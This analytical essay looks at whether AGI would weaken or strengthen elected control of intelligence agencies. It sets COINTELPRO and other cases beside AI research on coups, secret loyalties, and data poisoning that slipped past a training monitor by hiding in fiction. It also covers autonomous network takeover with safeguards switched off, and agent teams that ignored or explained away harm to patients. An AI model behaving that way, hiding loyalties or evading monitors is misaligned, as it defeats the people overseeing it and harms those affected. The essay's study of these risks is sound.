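Christopher Pyle learned about the Army's surveillance of civilians while he was a captain teaching at the Army's intelligence school. After he left the Army, he exposed it in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970, reporting that nearly 1,000 plainclothes agents were watching political activity across the country. He then persuaded more than 100 former agents to tell him what they had done, and helped Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee prepare its 1971 hearings. If the Army had used software to do the same work, Pyle would have had far fewer former agents to question.

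Mark Felt is a more awkward example, because his leaks helped to stop a president from misusing the government but also defended the FBI's independence from that president. In 1972 and 1973, as the FBI's second-highest official, he secretly helped the *Washington Post* reporter Bob Woodward investigate the Watergate burglary and the Nixon White House's cover-up. The White House was obstructing the Bureau's investigation, and Felt also resented that Nixon had chosen an outsider to succeed Hoover. But he did not expose the Bureau's own abuses, including COINTELPRO, which his inspectors had reviewed. In 1980 a jury convicted him of approving illegal break-ins during the hunt for the Weather Underground, a group that planted bombs. President Ronald Reagan pardoned him the next year.

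Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed the NSA's collection of telephone records in 2013, worked alone. He had been a system administrator, one of the technicians who keep an agency's computers running and can often open files unrelated to their work. Two months after his disclosures began, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said the agency planned to cut about 90 per cent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. AGI still seemed distant, but he was already presenting automation as a way to prevent leaks by reducing the number of people with access to secrets.

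Staff have kept silent much more often than these cases suggest. No FBI agent told the public about COINTELPRO in the fifteen years before burglars stole the files. The CIA's mail opening and the NSA's collection of telegrams stayed secret for at least two decades. Officers who talked could lose their careers or go to prison, and many believed in the work. The Church Committee found officials who had broken the law for long periods and defended their right to do so.

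A simple formula shows why the number of people still matters. If N people know a secret and each has the same small chance, r, of revealing it in any year, then

chance that the secret lasts T years = (1 − r)^(N × T)

Suppose r is one in a thousand. If 100 people know the secret, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If AGI lets the agency manage with ten people, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If overseers could find out what the agency is doing only through leaks, their chance of detecting it (p in the opening section's inequality) would fall from 63 to 10 per cent.

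The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and COINTELPRO suggests that it can be much too high for a loyal agency. If 500 agents had known about the programme and each had that chance of talking in a given year, the secret would almost certainly have come out within fifteen years. In an agency as loyal as Hoover's, few agents would ever have talked, so AGI would remove fewer likely witnesses than the formula implies.

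### Automation and the power to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and staff the police, army and intelligence services. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces. If a government antagonises those forces too much, or does too much harm to the people they come from, the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individual officers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both of these restraints on governments while making surveillance more accurate and far more widespread.

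The end of East Germany is a good example of the dependence on staff that AGI could remove. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform. The police and troops there did not shoot, and within weeks the government had opened the Berlin Wall. The Stasi had watched the opposition closely for years, but knowing who the protesters were did not help once nobody would use force against them. It's hard to say how much individual conscience contributed, because the crowd was also larger than the authorities had expected, local officials had appealed for calm, and Berlin had not given a clear order. A force of machines could also have lacked clear orders, but it would not have had a human force's reluctance to fire on neighbours.

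Pakistan is a strong counterexample, because there the security forces' power to overthrow a government protects the ISI from elected leaders. An army that could not refuse orders could not have made Prime Minister Gilani give the agency back in 2008. Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about citizens and the state, so they have less reason to distinguish an elected government from its generals. How automation affects elected control depends on who gives the machines their orders. In Pakistan that would almost certainly be the army, at least at first, and the generals would then no longer depend on their junior officers either.

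Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have an incentive to automate because AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Hoover had such a power base at the FBI. The effect of replacing his staff with AI would have depended on whom the systems obeyed. If they had followed the president's orders directly, a president would have found it much easier to end COINTELPRO, but also easier to carry out the Huston Plan. If they had followed only the director, Hoover would have been even harder to supervise, because no dissatisfied agent could have gone to the attorney general.

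How much an agency would gain depends on the kind of staff it replaced.

Analysts are the easiest staff to replace, since they mostly read, compare and write. They are also the most likely to notice that a report does not support its conclusion. Their objections have not always prevailed. In the case of King's adviser, headquarters overruled the field office, but it had to do so in writing, and the Senate later found the letter. If an agency tells a model to look for signs of disloyalty and the model finds some, there may be no disagreement for anyone to discover.

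Case officers recruit and manage human sources, often in person, and this work would be harder for an AI system to do. A frightened official deciding whether to betray a government may want to meet another person face to face. But much infiltration now happens online, where one system could maintain thousands of false identities for years. With such a system, an agency would also need fewer informants. Informants witness what an agency does, and some have testified against the agencies that paid them.

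Technicians install equipment, maintain networks and manage access to files. Some of this work is physical, but an agency that wants to keep its secrets has most to gain by replacing the technicians who run its computers, because a single administrator may be able to copy everything, as Snowden showed.

### What the CIA has said about its own use

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a July interview with The Washington Times (2025) that analysts were using AI to digest large volumes of information, translators to work faster, and operations officers to help plan their activities. The CIA had built some tools itself and was moving models onto the "high side", its classified computer systems. Ellis said the agency would push its whole workforce to use AI, and that officers who did not use it daily were "not going to be successful at CIA".

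He spoke about preparing for AGI, not using it. He thought it could be a "game changer" for intelligence, particularly in cyberspace and drone warfare, but said it was "still unclear" when it would arrive. The agency's science directorate and research laboratories were examining different ways researchers might build it, as was In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in companies whose technology the intelligence agencies want. He would not give details.

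Ellis described a CIA in which AI helps officers do their jobs, so the officers still know what is going on. He did not say that AI was running operations or that the agency planned to employ fewer people. He also had an obvious interest in presenting the CIA as modern, and an interview cannot show how much of its work AI does. But he wanted to hurry because of competition with China, which he called a race to "build, protect [and] govern AI faster". Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of rivalry to lead governments to hand over more and more work to AI, even if nobody sets out to remove the people who might object.

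### Who could still talk

An agency that replaced its analysts would still need engineers to install the models, connect them to its databases and repair them when they failed. It would also need suppliers, whose employees may learn what the AI they build is for. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had never worked for an intelligence agency, revealed that the telephone company had a locked room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. Outsiders can also identify suppliers, as Amnesty International did with the foreign companies behind the Pakistani government's surveillance systems.

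These people would be fewer, but each could reveal more. A clerk who opened letters in New York knew only about those letters, while an engineer who maintains the system that reads everyone's messages may know every target and every instruction. A single leak would therefore do more damage, but an agency can vet, pay and watch twenty engineers more easily than 20,000 clerks. It could also do without the supplier's staff by running a model that anyone can download, and eventually AGI could do the engineers' work.

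Logs are another possible source of leaks. An AI system can record every question an officer asks and every file the system opens, creating a more complete record than any Hoover's agents kept. But an agency can destroy its own records, as Hoover's FBI did after its burglaries. A log would help expose an agency only if someone outside its control held a copy, or if an engineer was willing to leak one.

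The agency's targets may also find out, but COINTELPRO's anonymous letters gave their victims little evidence, and AI-written letters would not even show an agent's handwriting. Victims might suspect a campaign, but they would still need a document or a witness to prove it.

### Whether AI workers would object

AI systems may refuse some orders, since their developers already train them to decline harmful requests, so an agency that replaced its staff with AI could still face objections. But among a thousand officers with different consciences, it takes only one to leak, while a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same judgment. If the model objects to an operation, the whole workforce might refuse at once, which has hardly ever happened in an intelligence agency. If it does not object, adding more copies does little to raise the chance that one will refuse or leak.

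There is also evidence that AI agents become less careful when they work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

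Teams chose money much more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. In the second programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A capable model that behaves well alone may therefore behave badly in a team, and results on one task do not predict results on another.

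The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed less harm. When they noticed it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Once the researchers accounted statistically for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank by 84 per cent. This explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

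Intelligence agencies already divide work so that few people know a whole secret. With AGI, one AI agent might collect a student's messages, another might summarise them, and a third might draft an anonymous letter to the student's parents. Each task could look harmless to an AI agent that saw nothing else. According to the Church Committee, the FBI had its human agents write "tell-tale" letters to student protesters' parents in the 1960s, but those agents knew what the letters were for.

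The study is only indirect evidence about such an operation. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and they gave the agents conflicting goals rather than unlawful orders. The agents also had no way to report wrongdoing to an outsider. In a further test, somewhat closer to political work, teams of AI consultants wrote proposals for ten imaginary clients, some of whom wanted help evading sanctions or manipulating public feeling about an election. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, another AI model judged the teams' proposals less ethical than a single agent's. The gap was smaller for most of the other models.

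The researchers found that the remedy that worked best was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole team. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. In the consulting test, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to make Opus 4.1's proposals more ethical than a single agent's. But whoever sets up the team decides whether any agent has that authority, and in a secret agency that would usually be the officials whose orders the agent might question.

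## How AGI could widen what an agency knows and its overseers do not

If an agency had few human witnesses, its overseers would have to learn what it was doing mainly from its AI systems and the officials who controlled them. AGI could make this harder. The agency might make choices that nobody could explain, have abilities that its overseers lacked, or use AI to gather information about the overseers. Somebody might also build a system that appeared to follow the law but secretly served one person.

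### Why a system chose a target

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, calls AI inside a secret agency a "double black box". In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article based on her 2025 book, she describes the outer box as the secrecy that keeps Congress, the courts and the public from seeing how officials make national security decisions. The inner box is the AI system, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot see why it made a particular recommendation.

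Suppose an AI system picks out a journalist, an agency starts reading her messages, and a senator on the intelligence committee wants to know why.

The senator would first have to learn that there was something to ask about. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. The laws that require agencies to notify Congress of covert action are designed for separate, identifiable actions. But a system that ranks people by how suspicious they seem may run all day and target the journalist without any official ever deciding to.

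If the senator did hear of the case, the agency's lawyers would be the obvious people to ask, but they might not be able to answer. Deeks explains why in *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book. A lawyer can ask an analyst for her reasons, but will find it much harder to learn which factors a model weighed. The lawyer may also be unable to trace the model's training data, especially if a contractor's engineers trained it, or to tell whether the agency collected some of that data without a necessary warrant. Even with simpler technology, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and described them wrongly to the surveillance court.

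The senator could then ask the engineers. Deeks expects engineers to gain power and lawyers and policymakers to lose it, because engineers decide which outcomes a system should favour, and those decisions amount to policy. An engineer might be able to say that the system flags people whose contacts resemble those of past suspects, but not which contacts counted against this journalist. The senator could also ask the system itself. A language model will readily generate reasons for a choice, but they may not be what produced it.

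Even a good answer would help only if somebody on the committee could judge it. Deeks says Congress was "woefully undereducated about AI" at least until the middle of 2023. Many officials responsible for using AI also admitted, in interviews with staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress set up, that they did not understand the basic concepts.

Finally, the senator would want to hold someone responsible. Outsiders already struggle to identify who made a secret mistake. They often cannot tell, for example, whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried out a drone strike. With AI, the fault might lie with the officer who relied on the system, the engineer who trained it, or the company that sold it. Deeks calls the combination "double unaccountability". The Freedom of Information Act, which helped expose COINTELPRO, does not apply to contractors.

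In the opening section's inequality, all this lowers p, the chance of detection. But when a system is opaque, the agency's own chiefs can't see the reasons for its choices either. Hoover knew why the FBI was pursuing Martin Luther King. A director who doesn't know why a system picked its targets has an honest excuse for not explaining the choices, but has also lost some control over the agency's work. Opacity therefore weakens elected control without necessarily giving the agency more freedom to choose its own aims.

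Human decisions are often just as hard to explain. The FBI's George Moore could not satisfactorily explain to the Senate why COINTELPRO had included King's organisation, and nobody could repeat the decision to find out. Investigators can rerun an AI system, so they could remove the journalist's articles about the agency from her file and see whether the system still chose her. If it did not, they would have evidence that the articles contributed to the original decision.

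But they could do this only if the agency gave them the system and the file. Secrecy is therefore the more serious of Deeks's two problems, and it is the one Congress knows how to reduce. Patel points out that the public understands some surveillance programmes much better because Congress required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release. She takes this as a sign that agencies could reveal more about their AI than they usually admit they can.

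### Abilities that only the agency has

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. A few people could also gain exclusive access to powerful AI, so nobody else could use or inspect it. The paper is most concerned about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

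An intelligence chief could benefit from each of these, but the chiefs who escaped elected control in the United States did not try to take over the government. Hoover wanted to keep his job, choose the Bureau's enemies and avoid embarrassment. A chief with aims like his would need much less from AI than someone plotting a coup.

| Risk factor | What a coup plotter would need | What a chief avoiding oversight would need |
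|---|---|---|
| Staff who obey only the leader | Enough soldiers or armed robots to hold the capital | A system that can run one secret programme |
| Exclusive access | A lead over the rest of the armed forces | A lead over a committee's staff |
| Secret loyalty | Military systems that change sides at the decisive moment | A reporting system that leaves out certain files |

AI could therefore make agencies more independent well before it could help anyone stage a coup. An agency chief who misled overseers would also take a smaller risk than a coup plotter, because officials who mislead a committee have often kept their jobs, while people who fail to overthrow a government usually go to prison. Some precautions against coups would not affect such a chief. For example, Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to seize power, but a director could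 hide a programme from Congress without any military systems.

Forethought describes how exclusive access could develop. Only a few organisations can build the most advanced AI, and rising costs or government centralisation could reduce their number. Once AI is better than people at AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or the officials who supervise it, could then insist on keeping the newest system to themselves, on grounds of security or productivity. An intelligence chief would have little need to press for this, because agencies routinely classify their best tools.

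VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than outsiders had known, and occasionally slows them down. His report is the only source for this, and he does not name the people who told him. He does not report that the NSA uses these models for its own spying, but an agency that tests a model before its release learns what the model can do months before most legislators could.

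Competition among AI companies is the best reason to doubt that an agency could keep much of a lead over its overseers. If several companies sell models nearly as good as the agency's, an oversight committee can buy one. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead, but it thinks a serious danger would remain even with several equal competitors.

An oversight committee with a model as good as the agency's would still not have the agency's data, so the agency could keep its advantage. The FBI had an advantage over the Senate in the 1960s because it had the files, not because its agents were more intelligent than senators. AGI would make such files more useful to whoever could open them, but the committee's model could not analyse documents the committee had never received.

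The agency might also share its access only with the president. Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, requires them to prioritize presidential directives, and allows only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. An elected leader would firmly control a security agency in that government, but the agency would also be well equipped to act as a political police force, because neither Congress nor the courts could see what the president had asked it to do.

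### Leverage over the overseers

Hoover had damaging information on only some politicians. With AGI, an agency could afford to keep a file on everyone who supervised it. At 10,000 words a day per person, the rate used in the previous section, ten years of messages to and from all 535 members of Congress come to about 26 billion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra could read them for about $208,000 at its commercial price. The agency would first have to get the messages, though, and collecting them for this purpose would be illegal.

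A senator who thought the agency knew about an affair, a debt or an illness might decide not to hold hearings on the agency, even if its director never threatened anyone. This would lower q, the chance of punishment.

An agency could also break into its overseers' computers to learn what they were investigating. The CIA's search of Senate investigators' files in January 2014 took little skill, because the agency ran the network they used. A committee's files would be safer on its own network, but AI has become much better at breaking into networks.

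Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this with Zero Energy, its hardest simulation of a company network. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that reviewers had checked the security of the network's design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had reported only in April that a model could complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

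Breaking in was also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The result therefore does not show that the model could break into a real legislature's network while defenders tried to stop it, or stay there unnoticed for the months an agency would need to follow a committee's investigation.

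The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not apply to the public versions. This limitation matters less for a security agency, which might persuade a supplier to remove the safeguards or might train its own model. The NSA employed expert hackers long before these models existed, but AI would let it attack more networks at lower cost, and fewer people would know if one of those networks belonged to Congress.

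Overseers also rely on the agency's own briefings. The FBI's reports exaggerated the communist threat, but every reader got the same report. An agency with AGI could write a different briefing for each senator, stressing terrorism to one and Chinese spying to another. It could do this using only facts, so neither senator would find an error. The evidence that AI could mislead overseers this way is weaker than the evidence that it could hack. Forethought expects advanced AI to be extremely persuasive, but the AI Security Institute tested only whether models could break into a network.

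The FBI's history is a reason not to overestimate leverage of any kind. Hoover's popularity protected him more than his files did, and better files would not have made him more popular. Spying on overseers can also turn them into enemies. The CIA's spying did this to Dianne Feinstein, who had often defended the intelligence agencies, though nobody at the CIA lost their job because of her anger.

A president who wanted to misuse an agency could use the same information against rivals in Congress. Legislators would then have reason to fear both the agency and the president, and might not be able to tell which had ordered the spying.

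### Loyalties hidden in training

An agency's AI system might appear to follow the law while secretly serving the director, the president, the company that built it or a foreign government. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to arrange this. In its example, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation then builds the same loyalty into its successors, some of which the military eventually uses. An intelligence agency that bought such a system would be a victim of the scheme, and so would its overseers.

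Developers try to prevent this partly by screening the text they train models on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such screen at Anthropic. The researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not want. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses when training its products. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

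The experiment shows that harmless-looking text can teach a model to behave badly, but not that anyone could corrupt a model an agency actually uses. The monitor was only one of several defences, and the researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. They trained a small model and never deployed it. A large model learns from far more text, so a small amount of bad data might affect it less, though the experiment cannot settle that. The experiment also produced broadly misaligned behaviour, while a secret loyalty would have to favour a particular person and stay hidden the rest of the time.

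However, the one-sided contest may resemble an attack by an insider fairly well. A senior engineer or chief executive might have a copy of the developer's monitor to practise on, which an outsider normally would not.

Developers can also test a model after training it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of models trained on false facts, found that the more a model still believed the true fact after training, the more misaligned it became. The filters the researchers tried could not pick out the most damaging data. But the resulting misbehaviour was broad, so standard tests of the finished model could still catch it. The researchers expect a model that misbehaves only under particular conditions to be much harder to catch, and a secret loyalty would probably work that way.

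A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a loyalty affects a model's behaviour in only one situation in a million, for example when somebody asks about the director's private bank account. If testers try n situations at random,

chance of finding the loyalty = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

With 100,000 tests, the chance is about 10 per cent, and the testers would need about 3 million tests to raise it to 95 per cent. Real testers would not choose situations at random, and those who suspected the director could ask about the director's money. The calculation matters more when testers have no idea whom the system might serve.

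In most agencies, though, a director could instruct the system to leave certain files out of its reports, and then classify the instruction. That would be simpler than giving the system a secret loyalty. Hoover's "Do Not File" procedure hid the FBI's burglaries in much the same way. A secret loyalty would be useful only if overseers could read the system's instructions or had chosen the system themselves. It is therefore a greater danger to well-supervised agencies than to those that already keep their overseers out.

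### A race and the loss of time

Governments are more likely to build powerful AI quickly and in secret if they think a rival might get there first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could destroy the democracy that won it. They were responding partly to a commission that advises Congress on China, which had recommended that the United States try to develop AGI first through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

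Katzke and Futerman take two premises from supporters of a race to build superintelligence, without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race could start a war between great powers or end with people losing control of the AI. Even if neither happened, they argue, the race would concentrate power inside the country that won.

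They reason that a system that could defeat China's armed forces would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could contain. Racing would make this worse, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. Their argument covers the whole state, but security agencies would have a large part in such a project. The agencies would probably vet its staff, protect its secrets from foreign spies and be among the first to use what it produced.

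The Manhattan Project is a good example of how secrecy weakens oversight. It cost about $2 billion, and the War Department told only a handful of congressional leaders what the money was for. The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and knew far more about the project than Congress did. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be secret but also think it would be too big to hide from a rival. The Manhattan Project helps reconcile these views, because it stayed hidden from most of Congress even though a rival knew about it.

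The premise of a decisive advantage is much harder to accept. Katzke and Futerman explain that superintelligence would have to improve military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites other sceptics, who expect spies to steal the technology and soon end the advantage.

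If they are right, the people who controlled the system would not necessarily have overwhelming power. But an agency can outmanoeuvre a congressional committee without being able to defeat China. The argument about haste and secrecy also still holds, because it depends on what officials believe. A president who thinks China is about to win will want to shorten a safety review whether or not there is anything to win. The risk of theft might even give officials a reason to tell fewer people.

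Those beliefs would come largely from the security agencies. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. American leaders would therefore need to know what China was doing, and they would have to ask agencies that would gain money and powers if the answer was alarming. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Outsiders can debate that view using public evidence, but they cannot check a secret report that contradicts it.

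### The weaknesses in encryption

Governments and AI companies are already keeping some powerful discoveries secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

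VandeHei reports that the companies had been discussing this privately with the Trump administration since the summer. At least three of them, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

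The companies had good reason to keep the details secret, because publishing an attack before people can replace the vulnerable systems would help criminals and foreign spies. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

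The NSA was still an awkward agency to tell first, because it breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American communications, and so can benefit from an unrepaired weakness. For several months it knew about a danger that most other users of the affected systems could not have known about. There is no public evidence that it used the findings to spy, and its later conduct is some evidence of good faith. On 2 December it announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). It urged users to switch to the new standards, which would make the weaknesses less useful to its own codebreakers.

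Outsiders found it very hard to judge how serious the danger was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of warnings that confused even cybersecurity experts. The NSA called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, and on the same day joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true, but nobody outside a small group could check. The companies' joint statement does not mention Congress. Members of the intelligence committees may have received secret briefings, but other legislators would have had to rely on the same public statements as everyone else.

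In this case, however, the agency did not have exclusive control of the information. Two private companies had made the discoveries, and either could have published them. Deeks hopes that technology companies will help restrain the government because agencies need their expertise. Patel doubts they will, because they are eager for national security work and often oppose regulation. The encryption case partly supports both views. The companies told the government about the weaknesses and pressed it to act quickly, but they also let it help decide what the public would hear.

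VandeHei also found that the administration had rejected or pulled back several AI models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He considers this sensible, and the NSA may well be the only federal agency with enough experts to do the testing. Nothing in his account suggests that the NSA is defying the president. The White House is involved, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the president's task force on superintelligence. But a president could use secret decisions about AI models to favour friendly companies or punish critical ones, and Congress could not easily find out. A company that thought officials had treated it unfairly might not want to complain, because it would need their approval for its next model.

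## Whether AGI could instead strengthen elected control

AGI could also help the people who supervise security agencies. It could read the files a committee doesn't have time to read, refuse orders that human officers used to carry out, and follow an elected leader's instructions rather than evade them, as Hoover did with presidents. The companies that build AGI could limit how the agencies use it.

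### Enough readers for every file

When the Church Committee asked whether the FBI had kept disrupting political groups after COINTELPRO ended, a full answer required searching more than 500,000 case files. If each file held 30,000 words, reading them all would have taken 500 people a working year, but the committee had about 150 staff for its entire inquiry. At the prices given earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra could read the files for about $160,000, and GPT-6 Luna for about $2,000.

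Overseers would gain most from using AGI to compare what an agency tells them with its records. In 1961 Hoover told the deputy attorney general that the FBI used hidden microphones "on a restricted basis", but its files recorded hundreds of secret entries to plant them. The NSA gave the surveillance court a false description of its list of 17,835 telephone numbers for almost three years. An AGI system with access to both the description and the list could have found the mismatch on the first day. In some reports of the 1960s, FBI agents credited a microphone's recordings to a "highly reliable informant", and a system could have checked each such informant against the FBI's register of real ones.

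Ramsey Clark missed the hint of COINTELPRO on the eighth page of Hoover's memorandum about the Klan. Any current language model would have picked it out for him.

The opening section's inequality, G > p × q × L, shows how AI could deter an unauthorised programme by making detection more likely. Suppose a director values the programme (G) at 10, the penalty (L) is 100, and the chance of punishment after detection (q) is 0.5. If a small committee staff has a 10 per cent chance of finding the programme (p), the expected penalty is 5 and the director goes ahead. If AI raises p to 60 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 30, which is enough to deter the director. With these figures, AI only has to raise p above 20 per cent to have that effect.

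But p depends on what the overseers' system receives as well as on how well it reads:

p = s × d

Here s is the chance that the incriminating record is among the files the system sees, and d is the chance that the system recognises it. The 60 per cent above assumes that the committee gets every file, so s is 1 and d is 0.6. If the agency chooses the files and s falls to 0.05, p falls to 3 per cent and the expected penalty to 1.5. Even if the system recognised every incriminating record it saw, making d equal to 1, the expected penalty would rise only to 2.5. A committee that had dismissed its human investigators to pay for the system could be worse off, because investigators also talk to victims and unhappy officers.

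Agencies have often chosen what their reviewers saw. The Justice Department lawyers who reviewed COINTELPRO in 1974 worked mainly from the FBI's summaries. Until 2024, FBI employees could search for Americans' messages with a tool that did not count the searches, so an AI auditor reading the official count would have missed those searches too. Hoover's agents destroyed their burglary records, but traces of some burglaries survived in other files, and an AI system with access to every file might have found those traces much earlier.

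The agencies could reasonably object to handing everything over, because a single system holding all of an agency's secrets would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and AI has made breaking into networks much easier. The agencies would probably offer to keep the overseers' system on their own computers. The CIA made the Senate's investigators accept that arrangement in 2009, and later searched the investigators' side of the network.

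Better detection also won't deter an agency if nobody can punish it. Even when p is 1, an agency will depart from its orders if q is smaller than G divided by L, which is 10 per cent in this example. Prime Minister Gilani's chance of enforcing a punishment against the ISI in 2008 was probably well below that, since he could not even move the agency to another ministry. Some overseers also prefer not to know what an agency is doing. Postmaster General Edward Day told the CIA he would rather not hear its secret, so he presumably would not have read an AI system's report either.

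So AI would help most in a country where overseers can already demand files and dismiss officials but don't have the staff to use those powers. The United States after 1976 fits that description much better than Pakistan does.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

An internal FBI memorandum from 1966 called the Bureau's burglaries "clearly illegal", yet FBI agents had been committing them for more than twenty years. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should use only AI agents that would refuse such work. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. The paper calls an agent without that limit an "AI henchman". A henchman would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble, so it would break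 the law whenever the boss was unlikely to be caught.

Human officials also have a personal reason to obey the law, because they can go to prison for breaking it and their victims can sometimes sue them, although various immunities protect federal officers in particular. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note.

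O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties on the AI agent itself. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this their central innovation, since the agent would have duties without the full rights of a person. O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar an agent from sensitive government roles unless its makers could show that it rigorously followed the law.

Such agents would have made the biggest difference where officials already knew they were breaking the law, as with the FBI's burglaries and the CIA's mail opening. Their effect on COINTELPRO is less clear. Mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators was legal, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which had little sympathy for the programme, found only apparent technical violations after a brief review. A law-following agent might still have refused to help get professors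 dismissed for their opinions, since the proposal covers core parts of the Constitution as well as criminal law, but that would have depended on how it interpreted the right to free speech.

Somebody would have to decide which interpretation of the law the agents followed, and in national security such interpretations are often secret. The president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, but usually leaves that job to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002 that office approved waterboarding. Its main legal analysis leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the office, withdrew it within weeks. An AI agent that deferred to the government's lawyers would have treated waterboarding as lawful for almost two years.

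O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the alternatives without settling on one. An agent that relied entirely on its own judgement might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. Prediction could also fail when a court did rule. The surveillance court secretly approved the bulk collection of telephone records from 2006, so an agent that predicted its rulings correctly would have helped to collect them for nine years before a public appeals court rejected the surveillance court's reading of the law in 2015.

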